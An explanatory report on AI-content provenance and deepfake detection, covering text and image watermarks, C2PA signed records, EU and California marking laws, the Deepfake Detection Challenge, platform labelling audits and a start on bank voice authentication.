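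OpenAI did not mention the risk of losing customers, but given the surveys, it is hard to believe that this played no part. The technical objections are valid, though they apply more to a propagandist than to a student who pastes in an essay. Even a watermark that only careless people leave in place would have been useful to schools in 2023, when the alternative was a detector that caught about a quarter of AI text. The concern about second-language writers is better founded, because a watermark shows that a model supplied the words but not whether the writer had permission to use it.

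On 5 October 2026 OpenAI announced in *Our approach to EU text provenance rules* that it would start watermarking text to comply with European law. *OpenAI text watermark detection drops to 17% after 25% of words change* (Rijo, 2026) reports that eligible text from ChatGPT and from Codex, the company's coding agent, would carry the watermark in the European Union within weeks. Outside the EU, ChatGPT's text would stay unmarked by default. Business customers who build on OpenAI's models could turn the watermark on for some models anywhere in the world, but it would be off by default.

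The new method, textGrain, also works through the choice of words. Rijo gives OpenAI's test results at a false-positive rate of 1%. On text about psychology, the checker found the mark in about 80% of 200-token passages and 95% of 400-token passages, but it did substantially worse on mathematics. Changing a quarter of the words reduced detection to 17%. That is far below the earlier figure of 99.9% and does not fit the 2024 claim that paraphrasing did little harm, although the earlier figures may describe a different method or much longer texts. OpenAI says textGrain matched or beat the other approaches it tried but has not given figures for the comparison.

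On the platform with a million posts, 10,000 of them AI-written, a checker that caught 80% of AI posts and wrongly flagged 1% of human ones would catch 8,000 and wrongly flag 9,900. Fewer than half of its flags would be correct, even if every AI post came from ChatGPT with its watermark intact. OpenAI could set a stricter threshold to reduce false flags, but the checker would then miss more AI posts. OpenAI has limited the checker to approved researchers and expert organisations, citing the risk of both kinds of error. By then, the best detectors that need no watermark were making far fewer errors on unedited text, although those results were for longer documents.

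### SynthID

Google introduced SynthID, a family of watermarks from its research laboratory, Google DeepMind, for images in 2023. By 2024, while OpenAI was still debating, Google was using the text version in its Gemini chatbot.

SynthID's text version chooses each token through a tournament. The program draws candidates using the model's own probabilities, so likely tokens enter more often, and pairs them off. The key and the preceding tokens determine a score of 0 or 1 for each candidate. The candidate with the higher score in each pair advances, with ties settled at random, and the rounds repeat with new scores until one candidate is left. The chosen tokens tend to have scored 1 in many rounds, which a checker with the key can measure. As in Aaronson's method, the program never chooses a token to which the model gave zero probability.

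Google DeepMind tested how watermarking affects the quality of Gemini's responses and published the results in *Nature* in 2024. In an experiment covering nearly 20 million responses, it served watermarked text to some users and compared how often people clicked thumbs up or thumbs down. Anthropic reports, in its account of Claude's watermark, that there was no statistically significant difference. In a separate controlled study, people who compared watermarked and unwatermarked answers side by side saw no difference in quality either.

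This is very good evidence that a company can watermark text at full scale without annoying users. It doesn't address the concern in OpenAI's survey, which was about users who learn that a watermark could expose them. A test of user satisfaction also doesn't measure how often the checker catches text after someone has tried to remove the watermark.

Google's SynthID now covers text, photographs, audio and video, according to the United Nations University. Google has also published code that lets others use the text version, which InfoQ (2026) says works with Hugging Face's widely used software. OpenAI began adding SynthID to its images in May 2026 and to supported audio by the end of July. Anthropic chose a version of the text method for Claude models launched from August 2026.

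Developers that use the same watermarking method don't necessarily share a detector. Anthropic points out that its key can establish only how likely Claude is to have helped write a text. A text by Gemini would look unmarked. The result also cannot distinguish a passage that Claude wrote from one that it heavily edited. A translation by Claude carries the mark throughout, whoever wrote the original, because Claude chose every word.

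### What a signed record proves

A second method, for images, audio and video, leaves the content alone and adds information about its provenance, meaning where it came from and how people have changed it since. The usual standard comes from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), a group of technology and media companies.

When a photographer takes a picture with a camera that supports the standard, the camera computes a hash of the image, a short string of characters that changes completely if anyone alters even one pixel. It then writes a statement of origin containing the hash and details such as the device and the time. It signs the statement with a private key that only the certificate holder controls, in this case the camera maker or the photographer's employer. The file carries the statement, the signature and the certificate as metadata.

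A reader's software uses the public key in the certificate to check that the signature matches the statement. This check fails if the statement has changed since it was signed. The software also checks that the certificate's issuer is on a list of trusted issuers. It then computes the image's hash again and compares it with the hash in the statement. The two differ if the image has changed.

Editing software can add a new signed statement that refers to the earlier one, so the file builds up a history. OpenAI's example is a picture of a caterpillar that a user generated with its image model DALL·E and then edited to add a Santa hat. The record names the tool and lists both steps.

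A valid record proves that a particular certificate holder signed this statement about this exact file, but not that the statement is true or that the picture shows what its caption says. For example, someone can point a certified camera at a screen displaying a fake. In September 2025 Nikon had to revoke the certificates it had issued for one of its cameras because a user found that its multiple-exposure mode would sign an image the camera had not taken. OpenAI's 2024 remark that signed metadata has no false positives is right about the signature but overstates the reliability of everything that happens before the signing.

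A missing record proves even less. OpenAI's *Advancing content provenance for a safer, more transparent AI ecosystem* (2026) lists ways a file can lose one. Someone can delete it deliberately. Uploading or downloading the file can remove it, because many services rewrite files and keep only the picture. Changing the format or size can break it, and a screenshot is a new file that never had it. If the record survives, the platform determines whether the reader sees it.

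A forger will avoid signed records by using a generator that doesn't add them or by taking a screenshot. Signed records are therefore much better at helping an honest photographer prove a picture is genuine than at exposing a dishonest one, and they help the honest photographer only if readers have learned to expect them.

A watermark in the pixels can survive a screenshot, which removes metadata, but it holds much less information than a signed record. OpenAI now adds both to its images, and in May 2026 it opened a web page where anyone can upload an image to check for either. If the tool finds neither, the result is inconclusive. Two years earlier, OpenAI had given selected testers a detector that needed neither a watermark nor a signed record. It recognised about 98% of DALL·E 3's images and wrongly flagged fewer than 0.5% of images not made by AI, but it attributed 5–10% of other generators'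 images to DALL·E 3.

### Whether deepfake warnings started this work

The dates fit the warnings that preceded the 2020 US election fairly well at the start and badly at the end.

| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| June 2019 | OpenAI's testimony to Congress on synthetic media |
| November 2019 | Adobe, the New York Times and Twitter announce the Content Authenticity Initiative |
| November 2020 | US presidential election |
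| February 2021 | Adobe, Arm, the BBC, Intel, Microsoft and Truepic found C2PA |
| January 2022 | First version of the C2PA standard |
| 2023 | Adobe's image generator Firefly attaches signed records; Leica sells the first camera that does |
| Early 2024 | OpenAI attaches them to images from DALL·E 3 |

The Content Authenticity Initiative began within five months of the testimony, but its standard was finished fourteen months too late for the election. The standard was ready before image generators became popular in the summer of 2022, but no camera on sale used it. Camera makers took almost two years to release the first model that did, which is quick for hardware, and the records did little good while so few photographs had one.

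The stated reasons for these systems are mixed. Adobe's 2019 announcement was about attribution, so that creators would get credit for their work and audiences could judge whether what they see is authentic. People had had reason to doubt photographs for decades because of Photoshop, so Adobe would have had cause to build such a system even without deepfakes.

*AMP: Authentication of Media via Provenance*, a January 2020 paper from a group at Microsoft, was more explicit. It begins with the spread of easy tools for altering and synthesising media, predicts that detection will fail as fakes improve, and concludes that publishers will have to certify the source of what they publish. Microsoft was working on this with the BBC, the New York Times and the Canadian broadcaster CBC, and C2PA combined their project with Adobe's. When the founders announced C2PA in 2021, they said its purpose was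 to tackle disinformation and online content fraud. Microsoft's chief scientist, Eric Horvitz, said at the time that advances in AI and graphics had made deception much worse.

The prospect of convincing AI fakes was one reason the founders gave, and the main one for Microsoft. But they were reacting to tools that anybody could already use and to a general alarm about deepfakes that predated OpenAI's testimony, so it is doubtful that any one developer's warning prompted their work.

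Voice Engine is a clearer case of a developer following its own advice. When OpenAI announced it in March 2024, the company asked for faster adoption of ways to trace recordings. It had built an audio watermark into the preview, and on 7 May it joined C2PA's steering committee. But the watermark protected people only against Voice Engine, which almost nobody could use. OpenAI began marking its generally available audio, and released a public tool to check for the marks, more than two years later.

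### What the law requires

Since 2 August 2026, Article 50(2) of the European Union's AI Act has required companies that provide systems for generating audio, images, video or text to mark the output in a machine-readable form and make it detectable as artificial. The technique must be effective, interoperable, robust and reliable as far as is technically feasible. It is open to argument whether a text watermark that fades when someone changes a quarter of the words meets that standard. The Act exempts systems that only help with standard editing or don't substantially alter the user's input. It gives no general exemption to open-source systems, even though their users can remove the mark. Fines can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

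Article 50(4) places separate duties on whoever uses the system. They must disclose deepfakes and any AI-written text they publish to inform people on matters of public interest. The duty for text does not apply if a person has reviewed it and someone takes editorial responsibility. Stan (2026), in *Claude watermark marks more than the EU AI Act asks*, notes the odd result that a newspaper can print, without a label, an article written entirely by a model, while an email that Claude has only proofread may carry a watermark. The next day, Anthropic in effect replied that a light proofread leaves too few of Claude's own words for the watermark to register.

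Lawmakers delayed part of the marking duty shortly before it began on 2 August 2026. The EU's Official Journal published an amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, on 24 July, and the law firm Cooley says it entered into force on 27 July. The law gave systems already on the market before 2 August until 2 December 2026 to start marking their output. That deadline has passed, so the duty now covers both old and new systems.

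Independent experts drafted a voluntary code of practice on how to comply with the Act, and the European Commission announced the final version on 10 June (*Commission publishes Code of Practice on marking and labelling AI-generated content*, 2026). Companies that don't sign the code must still obey the Act. Anthropic counts around 190 signatories. Information Age names Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI among those that have agreed to the rules, and notes an exception for very short text. The Commission added guidelines on the transparency duties on 20 July, according to the law firm DLA Piper (2026), less than two weeks before the duties began.

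The law removed the commercial objection based on OpenAI's survey, because rivals may no longer offer unmarked text in Europe. OpenAI limits ChatGPT's text watermark to the EU, but Anthropic marks the text of its new models worldwide, saying it has no durable way to limit the marking by region.

AI companies have been faster to watermark their output than to let other people check for the watermarks. A watermark that only its maker can read is of no use to a teacher or an editor. Anthropic said in August 2026 that it would soon offer customers a way to check text for Claude's watermark, and OpenAI's checker was open only to approved applicants when it launched. On the day the extra time ran out, Byrne (2026), in *Despite the EU AI Act’s watermarking rule, AI firms struggle to recognise*, reported that Aaronson was "gratified" that the law had passed but "disappointed" that the public had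 no effective tools for detection.

California's AI Transparency Act applies to companies whose generative systems have more than a million monthly users and are available in the state. These companies must offer a free public tool for checking whether their own system made or altered an image, video or audio recording, but the law doesn't cover text. They must also put a hidden disclosure in such content that names the company, the system and the time of creation, and let users add a visible label. The penalty is $5,000 per violation, and each day counts as a new violation.

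Governor Gavin Newsom signed the law in September 2024, to take effect in January 2026. An amendment in October 2025 delayed the start to 2 August 2026, the same day as the European duty, and added rules for other points where a record of origin can fail. From January 2027, large online platforms must let users see the origin data in a file and may not knowingly strip it out. From January 2028, makers of cameras and phones must let buyers in California record a picture's origin when they take it.

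## Online platforms: the deepfake detection contest, rules and labels

Social media companies prepared more visibly for deepfakes than they had for GPT-2. By February 2020, nine months before the US presidential election, Google and Facebook had paid for large collections of fake videos, Facebook was running a detection contest with $1 million in prizes, and Facebook, Twitter and YouTube all had rules on manipulated video. But the best programs in the contest did badly at detecting fakes from the internet, and Facebook's rule didn't cover edits made with ordinary software. Platforms have since come to rely on labels for AI-made content. Journalists tested these labels in 2025 and 2026 by posting AI-made content, and much of it went unlabelled.

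### Warnings from 2017 to 2019

Deepfakes became widely known in late 2017, when a Reddit user posted pornographic videos with actresses' faces swapped in. Free software soon let anyone with a consumer graphics card do the same. The warnings that followed were about a tool attackers already had, so defenders could only prepare for its wider use.

WITNESS, a human rights organisation that helps people document abuses on video, wanted to bring the main actors together before a crisis and to push back against apocalyptic talk (WITNESS, 2018). It also pointed out that crudely edited videos, and old videos with new descriptions, were already feeding cycles of violence. It held an expert meeting in June 2018 and published the recommendations a month later in *Mal-uses of AI-generated Synthetic Media and Deepfakes* (2018). It called the project *Prepare, Don't Panic*, and its programme director,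 Sam Gregory, was still giving that advice in December 2019, in the European Science-Media Hub's *A scientist's opinion* (2019).

The US government was already funding detection tools by then. DARPA, its military research agency, launched the Media Forensics programme in 2016 to develop tools for detecting tampering in images and video. A successor, Semantic Forensics, added tools for finding errors of meaning, such as a face with mismatched earrings. Media Forensics began before anyone used the word "deepfake", so it can't count as a response to these warnings.

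In September 2019, Google published about 3,000 fake videos of 28 paid actors for researchers to train detectors on. Facebook announced a much larger project the same month.

### How the Deepfake Detection Challenge worked

Facebook (now Meta) set up the contest with Microsoft, the Partnership on AI and researchers from eight universities. According to Meta's *Deepfake Detection Challenge Results* (2020), it ran from 11 December 2019 to 31 March 2020, and 2,114 participants submitted 35,109 programs.

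The organisers first needed training material. Dolhansky, Bitton and colleagues (2020) explain in *The DeepFake Detection Challenge (DFDC) Dataset* that most earlier collections showed fewer than 100 people, many of whom had never agreed to take part. A detector trained on so few faces may learn to recognise the faces instead of the signs of tampering. Facebook hired 3,426 actors who consented to having their faces altered, and filmed them indoors and outdoors without professional lighting. It used 960 of them in the finished dataset.

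Most of the fakes were made with the same method as most public deepfakes at the time. A program called an encoder learns to reduce pictures of two people to a compact description of things like pose and lighting. Two decoders, one for each person, learn to rebuild that person's face from the description. To make a swap, the user runs a frame of the first person through the encoder and then through the second person's decoder, which produces the second person's face with the first person's expression. The user then blends the new face into the original frame.

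Each pair of people needed its own face-swapping model, which took about a day to train on one graphics processor. Training every possible pair among the first 857 actors would have taken nearly 1,000 processor-years. Facebook instead paired people who looked alike, which also made the swaps more convincing, and trained 6,683 models in 18 processor-years. It also used several other face-swapping methods, and included some that gave poor results because deepfakes in circulation are often poor.

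Contestants received about 119,000 ten-second clips for training, 100,000 of them fake. They could check their progress on a public leaderboard, which used 4,000 more clips with different actors. The organisers had altered most of these clips by blurring them, changing the frame rate or overlaying text and shapes.

The final ranking used 10,000 clips that no contestant ever saw. Facebook had made half of them in the same way as the contest's other clips, with some new alterations such as a dog-face filter. The other half came from the internet and included genuine videos and deepfakes. Some clips, such as make-up tutorials, were chosen because they were hard to classify.

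For each clip, a program had to give a probability p that it was fake. The organisers scored the answers by log loss:

L = −(1/n) × Σ [y log p + (1 − y) log(1 − p)]

Here n is the number of clips, and y is 1 for a fake and 0 for a genuine clip. A lower score is better. Answering 50% for every clip scores 0.69. A program that gives the correct answer a 90% probability scores 0.11 on that clip, while one that gives the wrong answer a 99% probability scores 4.6, about 44 times as much. About 40% of the final submissions scored worse than they would have by answering 50% for every clip.

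### Why the best entry was right only 65% of the time

The best accuracy on the public clips was 82.56%, and the best on the unseen clips was 65.18%. These figures belong to different entries, though people often describe them as one program's drop in accuracy. Selim Seferbekov's winning entry had ranked fourth on the public leaderboard. The other four prize-winners had ranked 37th, 6th, 10th and 17th, so the entry that reached 82.56% was not among the winners. VentureBeat still used the higher figure in its headline, *Facebook detection challenge winners spot deepfakes with 82% accuracy*.

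Part of the gap comes from picking the best of thousands of entries, some of which will score well on a particular set of 4,000 clips by luck. Contestants could also adjust their programs until the public score improved. The winner's results on the two halves of the final test point to a bigger cause.

| Clips in the final test | Winner's log loss |
|---|---|
| Made for the contest | 0.198 |
| From the internet | 0.661 |
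| All | 0.428 |
| Answering 50% to everything, for comparison | 0.693 |

The winner coped well with new actors and new disturbances in clips made by Facebook, but on internet clips it was barely better than a program that always answered 50%. The overall accuracy of 65% doesn't show this difference. With a cut-off at 50%, every wrong answer adds at least 0.69 to the total log loss, so an average of 0.198 on Facebook's clips means that the winner got at most 29% of them wrong. If it got at least 71% of those clips and 65% of all clips right, it got at most 59% of the internet clips right.

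Still, the programs had some ability to detect real deepfakes. The best AUC on internet clips was 0.73, compared with 0.5 for guessing. Log loss was so poor partly because the programs made overconfident predictions on unfamiliar material. Dolhansky and colleagues take the AUC as evidence that training on their data carries over to real deepfakes. It does to some extent, but not enough for a platform to use the programs.

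If half the internet clips were fake, as in the final test as a whole, the winning model wrongly flagged about 0.2% of the genuine ones at a threshold that caught 10% of the fakes, and about 77% at a threshold that caught 90%. At the stricter threshold, 98% of its flags in the test were correct, but on a platform with a million videos, 1,000 of them fake, it would catch 100 fakes and wrongly flag about 2,000 genuine videos. Even this example is generous to the model, because Dolhansky and colleagues thought the true share of fakes might be below one in a million.

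Computing power was not the obstacle, because a typical contest entry took about 3.6 seconds to check a ten-second clip on a single processor. About a dozen processors could therefore have checked 300,000 clips a day.

### Whether Facebook used the results

The contest's timing and Facebook's stated reasons for it both fit a response to advance warning. It finished seven months before the election, and Facebook's chief technology officer, Mike Schroepfer, told reporters that he wanted to be "prepared in advance and not be caught flat footed", according to The Jerusalem Post's *Identifying 'deepfakes' remains major challenge in cyberspace*. He also said that deepfakes were not currently a big issue for the company, so Facebook was preparing for a misuse that had hardly begun. Facebook later described the contest as a way to give researchers a stronger incentive to work on detection.

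The contest's effect on Facebook's site is much less clear. Facebook already had a deepfake detector, and Engadget told readers not to expect the winning programs on Facebook's servers soon. VentureBeat reported that Schroepfer planned to use the findings to improve the existing detector. Facebook researchers, who were ineligible for prizes, also entered the contest, but their final program ran into time problems and never appeared on the leaderboard.

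Biometric Update's *Some surprising questions, fewer insights after Deepfake Detection Challenge* concluded that the contest had produced few if any insights anyone could act on, which seems too harsh. Before 2020, a platform might reasonably have believed that detection needed only more data and more talent. Facebook supplied both, and the results gave platforms a clear reason to fund other approaches as well. Meta's results page recommends looking at context and provenance.

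### Detection after the contest

Later tests on fakes found online had a similar outcome. Deepfake-Eval-2024, a collection of images, video and audio that circulated online in 2024, contained many fakes made by methods newer than face swapping. The AUC of open-source detectors was about 50% lower on its videos, 48% lower on its audio and 45% lower on its images than on older test sets. Commercial products did better but did not match human forensic analysts.

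Many people have since started asking chatbots whether a video is real, which is usually a mistake. NewsGuard, which rates news outlets, showed chatbots fake videos made with Sora, OpenAI's video generator. ChatGPT failed to recognise 92% of them as fake, according to The Decoder's *ChatGPT fails to spot 92% of fake videos*. The chatbots also seldom warned users that they could not detect AI-generated videos. ChatGPT did so in 2.5% of tests, Google's Gemini in 10% and Grok, from Elon Musk's company xAI, in 13%.

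Gemini did recognise Google's own images in all five tests after NewsGuard removed the visible watermark. Tools that recognise one company's output can do well, as OpenAI's detector for DALL·E 3 did in 2024, but many companies don't offer one. In August 2026 Indicator, an online publication about digital deception, looked for detectors for the output of thirteen companies. It found detectors for six and fooled all but one of those it found.

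These results are much worse than what Pangram and others achieved on unedited text by 2025. A fake video also goes through more processing that can damage the evidence that it is fake, since each platform compresses and resizes what users upload.

### The rules of early 2020

The three large American platforms published rules on manipulated media within a month of each other. The rules differed mainly in whether they depended on how a video was made or on the harm it might do.

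| Platform | What it would remove or label | What fell outside |
|---|---|---|
| Facebook, January 2020 | Removed AI-made or AI-altered video likely to convince an average person that someone said words they did not say | Edits without AI, invented actions, audio alone, still images, parody and satire |
| Twitter, February 2020 | Could label altered or synthetic media, and would probably remove it if the poster shared it deceptively and it was likely to cause serious harm | Genuine footage with a false description |
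| YouTube, February 2020 | Removed doctored video that misled viewers and might cause serious harm | Clips taken out of context, and misleading edits without such a risk |

Twitter and YouTube could act against a video that someone slowed down or cut with ordinary software. Facebook's ban covered only one use of the technique that people were warning about.

Facebook could still reduce the audience for a video that the ban did not cover. Independent fact-checkers working with the company could rate any image, audio or video as "altered", whatever the technique. Facebook then covered the post with a warning screen and ranked it lower in users' feeds. But fact-checkers could review only a small part of what people posted, and the company sent them the posts that were spreading fastest.

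### The altered Biden video

Four years later, a video of President Biden led to a thorough public examination of the limits of Facebook's rule. In May 2023 a user posted a seven-second clip of him voting in the 2022 midterm elections with his adult granddaughter. In the original footage he places an "I Voted" sticker above her chest, as she had asked, and kisses her on the cheek. Someone had looped the moment of contact to make it look like indecent touching, and the caption called him a paedophile.

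A user who had reported the post appealed to the Oversight Board, a body Meta created to review its decisions about individual posts. The Board's *Altered Video of President Biden* (2024) agreed with Meta that the post did not break the rule, which covered only videos made with AI that showed people saying things they had not said. This video was made without AI and showed Biden doing something he had not done.

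The Board then criticised the rule itself as incoherent. Nearly every phone can edit video, and the experts the Board consulted broadly agreed that edits made without AI were common and not necessarily less misleading than AI edits. The Board asked Meta to extend the rule to audio, to content showing people doing things they had not done, and to every method of editing. It also asked Meta to name the harms it wanted to prevent, such as interference with voting, and recommended labelling misleading media instead of removing it, unless it broke another rule.

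The case is better evidence that the rule was badly written than that it caused harm. The post had about 30 views, although other copies of the clip had gone viral in January 2023, and the Board thought the loop was obvious enough that it probably wouldn't mislead the average user. A rule covering only convincing fakes might have left the post up too, however the clip was made.

Facebook had some reason to limit its original rule to AI-made speech. A rule against every misleading edit would have forced reviewers to judge millions of trimmed and captioned clips, while AI-made speech was rare and, in 2020, hardly ever innocent. But WITNESS had named crude editing as an existing problem eighteen months before Facebook wrote its rule, which addressed only the part of the warning about future threats.

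### From removal to labels

According to Meta's *Labeling AI Content*, the company began labelling a wider range of video, audio and images in May 2024, in response to the Board's recommendation and its own consultations. Meta added a label when it detected a standard marker of AI origin in an image, or when the uploader disclosed that the content was made with AI. The label now reads "AI info".

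For video, that left Meta dependent on the honesty of the people posting it. The weakness became clear in June 2025, two days into a war between Israel and Iran, when a Facebook page posing as a news source posted an AI-made video of ruined buildings in Haifa. The video got more than 700,000 views. Six users reported it, but Meta did not review it and no fact-checker rated it. The Oversight Board's *Board Calls for New Rules on Deceptive AI During Conflicts*, published in March 2026, overturned Meta's decision to leave the video without a "High Risk AI" label.

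The Board found that Meta could label a video only if the user disclosed its origin or staff escalated the case to the content policy team, which rarely happened. Neither method could keep up with the volume of fakes during a war. The Board made seven recommendations, including stronger detection tools, signed records of origin on everything Meta's own AI produces, and a separate set of rules for AI content.

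Mansour, the Board's co-chair, writes in *Meta Should Move Faster and Bolder on AI Content* that when Meta replied in May, it declined to create separate rules, said its work already covered one recommendation and described three others as partly implemented. It was still assessing whether it was feasible to label high-risk content more often and to explain its penalties for people who don't disclose AI content. Some earlier recommendations had been under assessment for more than two years.

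After the Board asked Meta about the accounts behind the Haifa page, the company disabled three of them for inauthentic behaviour, and the page, which had been eligible to earn money from viewers, disappeared. Meta could tell that something was wrong with those accounts without recognising that the building was AI-made, which fits the large platforms' public statements in 2019 about relying on signals other than content.

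### The rules in force in 2026

YouTube decided before August 2026 to label AI-made videos automatically, even when their creators don't disclose the use of AI. The Next Web's *YouTube will now automatically label AI-generated videos* reports that a label doesn't affect recommendations or the creator's income. This gives honest creators no reason to avoid the label, but a popular fake can still earn as much as before.

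Meta, by contrast, has begun to penalize undisclosed AI use. Until December 2026, it required labels on realistic video and audio but not on images, according to its help pages. On 2 December, it extended the requirement to realistic images. Bell (2026), in *Meta will start penalizing accounts that don't label 'realistic' AI content*, reported that creators who don't disclose AI use will reach fewer people on Facebook and Instagram. The change took effect immediately, according to EconoTimes' *Meta Cuts Recommendation Reach for Unlabeled Realistic AI Content* (2026).

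According to Dupré (2026), in *Meta Signals Major Shift Against the Unlabeled AI-Generated Content*, when Meta detects realistic AI content without a label, it limits the post's reach and tells the creator. The creator can then add the label or ask for a review. If an account repeatedly breaks the rule, Meta will stop recommending it to new people. Obvious cartoons and lightly edited pictures need no label.

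Instagram applies a similar penalty to whole accounts. Profiles built around an AI-generated person must carry an "AI-generated profile" label or lose recommendations and, as a result, some income, according to MediaPost's *Instagram Limits Reach For Creator Profiles Without 'AI-Generated' Label*. When Instagram introduced an earlier version of the label in May 2026, it promised that labelling would not affect an account's reach.

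Penalizing people who don't disclose is a sensible addition to a system that had relied on them to volunteer information against their own interests. The penalty was three days old on 5 December 2026, and its effect depends on how much undisclosed content Meta can detect.

### The Munich accord on elections

On 16 February 2024, eleven days after the Biden decision, AI developers and social media companies announced a joint voluntary agreement at the Munich Security Conference to combat election deepfakes. PBS's *Tech giants sign voluntary accord to combat election deepfakes generated with AI* (2024) reported 20 signatories at the launch, and the number later grew to 27.

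Munich Security Conference's *A Tech Accord to Combat Deceptive Use of AI in 2024 Elections* (2024) covers convincing AI-made audio, video and images that misrepresent candidates or election officials, or that give voters false information about when, where and how to vote. It does not cover machine-written text, research demonstrations or products mainly for businesses. The signatories acknowledged that "cheapfakes", fakes made by traditional editing, could do the same harm, but promised nothing specific about them.

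The companies committed themselves to eight steps through 2024:

- develop technology to mark or recognise AI content
- assess their models for election risks
- try to detect deceptive content on their platforms
- respond to what they detect
- share tools and good practice with each other
- tell the public what they are doing
- consult outside experts and civil society
- support public education

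Much of the wording commits companies only to try. They would be "seeking to" detect deceptive content and "working toward" attaching machine-readable information to AI output, which makes these promises hard to break. Three months later, CyberScoop reported that policymakers and researchers had not seen enough concrete action.

*Tech Companies Pledged to Protect Elections from AI* (2025), by the Brennan Center, a law and policy institute in New York, reviewed the results a year after the signing. It looked at three opportunities companies had to report progress: a letter from Senator Mark Warner in May 2024, an update for the accord's website in September, and the Center's own request in December. Of the signatories, 85% replied to Warner, fewer than half supplied a website update, and 12 of the 27 answered the Center. Only ElevenLabs, Google, LG AI Research, Microsoft, OpenAI and TikTok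 responded every time.

Across the three occasions, companies addressed an average of 66.4% of the commitments. The substance of their responses varied a lot. Google gave Warner details of information panels and a €25 million contribution to media literacy and fact-checking. X, formerly Twitter, wrote that its safety teams "remain alert" to manipulation but did not describe what they did.

These ratings don't establish which promises the companies kept. The Brennan Center's *How Tech Companies Performed on Their Promises to Protect Elections from AI* (2025) explains in its appendix that the reviewers accepted every claim as true and checked none independently. "Commitment met" means that a company described enough specific actions. Of the "not met" ratings, 65.5% went to companies that had submitted no report, so a company could have done good work and still failed. The Center blames the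 accord, which had no common measures and no independent audit.

### What users see when someone posts AI content

Outsiders can test labelling without the companies' help by posting AI-made content and checking whether it gets labelled. Platforms had good notice of the hardest case, realistic video. OpenAI said in early 2024 that it was testing Sora, more than a year and a half before it released the Sora app in autumn 2025. When AI videos then spread across social media, Nabiha Syed, who runs the Mozilla Foundation, said in The Star's *AI videos have flooded social media. No one was ready* (2025) that the platforms "should have been prepared".

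In October 2025, reporters made a video with Sora for The Washington Post's *We uploaded a fake video to 8 social apps* (2025). They confirmed that the file carried Content Credentials, the public name for C2PA's signed records of origin, and posted it on eight platforms. All eight removed the record. Only YouTube told users anything, and it put the words "Altered or synthetic content" in a description that viewers had to open. A test of one video can't give a rate, but the result leaves little doubt that platforms were removing the records. Google, Meta and Microsoft, which owns LinkedIn, sat on C2PA's steering committee.

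Indicator ran a larger audit around the same time. Over three weeks it published 516 posts containing AI images and video on Instagram, LinkedIn, Pinterest, TikTok and YouTube. The platforms correctly labelled 169 of them, or 33%. Pinterest did best, with 55%. TikTok labelled only content from its own AI tool, while Google and Meta often failed to label content made with their own generators.

Indicator's *AI labeling is still very much a work in progress* repeated the exercise in March 2026 with more than 200 items made with Google, Meta and OpenAI tools. LinkedIn and Pinterest each labelled 67%, YouTube about half and TikTok about a third. Instagram labelled 15 of 105 images, or 14%, and was the only platform that had not improved.

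*AI disclosure on social media*, from the International Press Telecommunications Council (IPTC), traces most of these failures to a technical cause: each platform checks only some of the places where image generators put their AI labels. IPTC maintains a standard tag for pictures made by AI. Meta's generator writes the tag into the file's ordinary metadata. OpenAI and Google put it inside a C2PA record, but they use different versions of the C2PA format.

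| Platform | Recognises Meta's images | Recognises OpenAI's | Recognises Google's |
|---|---|---|---|
| LinkedIn | No | Yes | Yes |
| Pinterest | Yes | Yes | No |
| Instagram | Some | No | No |

LinkedIn and Pinterest each scored 67% because they recognised two of the three generators. In this test, the companies only had to read each other's tags. They did not have to judge whether a picture looked real, and nobody was trying to deceive anyone. IPTC recommends that generators write the tag in both places, which is a modest request given that the companies had promised in Munich two years earlier to cooperate on this.

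Posts meant to mislead probably go unlabelled even more often. For Science Feedback's *What our second measurement says about misinformation on major platforms in Europe*, professional fact-checkers examined a sample of posts from October 2025 on six platforms in France, Spain, Poland and Slovakia. Only 16.5% of the misinformation containing AI-made images or video had a visible label, half the rate in Indicator's first audit. The researchers saw no labels on such posts on X or Instagram.

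Two other studies help explain the low rates. *Labeling AI-generated Content on Short-Form Video Platforms*, a thesis from Delft University of Technology based on 12,315 videos, found that TikTok relied mostly on creators to apply labels and did little to enforce its rules. YouTube's short videos carried more labels, but YouTube didn't disclose who had applied them. AI Forensics, a research group that audits platforms, found labels, often buried among hashtags, on about half of the AI imagery in TikTok's search results. On Instagram the figure was 23%, but the sample was only 13 posts.

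### Deezer's labels for AI music

The music streaming service Deezer runs its own detector on the recordings it receives instead of waiting for uploaders or metadata to identify AI-generated music. It labels the tracks that the detector identifies as fully AI-generated and keeps them out of its recommendations. In *AI music toggle lets users filter content* (October 2026), Deezer reported that it was receiving nearly 90,000 such tracks a day, more than half of all uploads on peak days. They accounted for only 1–3% of listening.

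That share makes detection much easier to use than it was for Facebook in 2020. When half of all uploads are AI-generated, even a detector that wrongly flags 1% of human recordings will be right about nearly all the tracks it flags. Deezer's count leaves out any AI-generated tracks that its detector missed.

Deezer also has a financial reason to detect AI-generated tracks. In 2025, up to 85% of the plays of these tracks were fraudulent, typically from programs that play a track repeatedly to collect royalties. Fraudulent plays take money from the pool that pays real musicians. A social network, by contrast, can earn advertising income from a fake video as long as people watch it. Science Feedback found that 81% of eligible low-credibility YouTube channels appeared to be earning money.

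## Banks, public consultations and schools: changing procedures that trusted a voice or a text

A platform must recognise an AI-made video before it can label it, but a bank, public agency or school can often stop relying on whatever AI can now fake. *Deepfakes and the AI Arms Race in Bank Cybersecurity* (Barr, 2025) describes an attempted fraud at Ferrari in which a caller imitated the chief executive's voice, down to his southern Italian accent. The fraud failed because another executive asked a personal question that only the real chief executive could have answered, so nobody had to judge whether the voice was artificial.

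A defence like this doesn't need updating every time generators improve. The inconvenience falls mostly on honest people, who must answer an extra question or sit an exam on work they could have done at home.

| Institution | What it relied on | What AI changed | What it can use instead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bank | The caller sounds like the customer | Software can copy a voice from a short sample | A code, a registered device, or a call back to a known number |
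| Public agency | Many differently worded comments come from many people | One program can write them all | The strength of the arguments, and checks on who sent them |
| School | An essay written at home is the student's own | A chatbot can write it | A supervised exam, or a conversation about the work |

### How a voiceprint check works

Many banks let customers prove who they are over the telephone by speaking. AIB's *What is Voice ID?* explains the system at one Irish bank, and most others work in much the same way:

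1. The customer enrols during an ordinary call. Staff first check the customer's identity in the usual way, and the customer then repeats the phrase "My Voice is my Password". Software turns the recordings into a voiceprint, a set of measurements of how that person speaks.
2. On later calls the customer says the phrase again, and the software compares the new recording with the stored voiceprint.
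3. The comparison produces a score. If the score reaches a threshold, the caller passes without answering security questions. In Voice ID, a product Amazon sold to call centres, the customer company set this threshold anywhere from 0 to 100, according to AWS's *AuthenticationConfiguration*. (AWS is Amazon's cloud computing business.)

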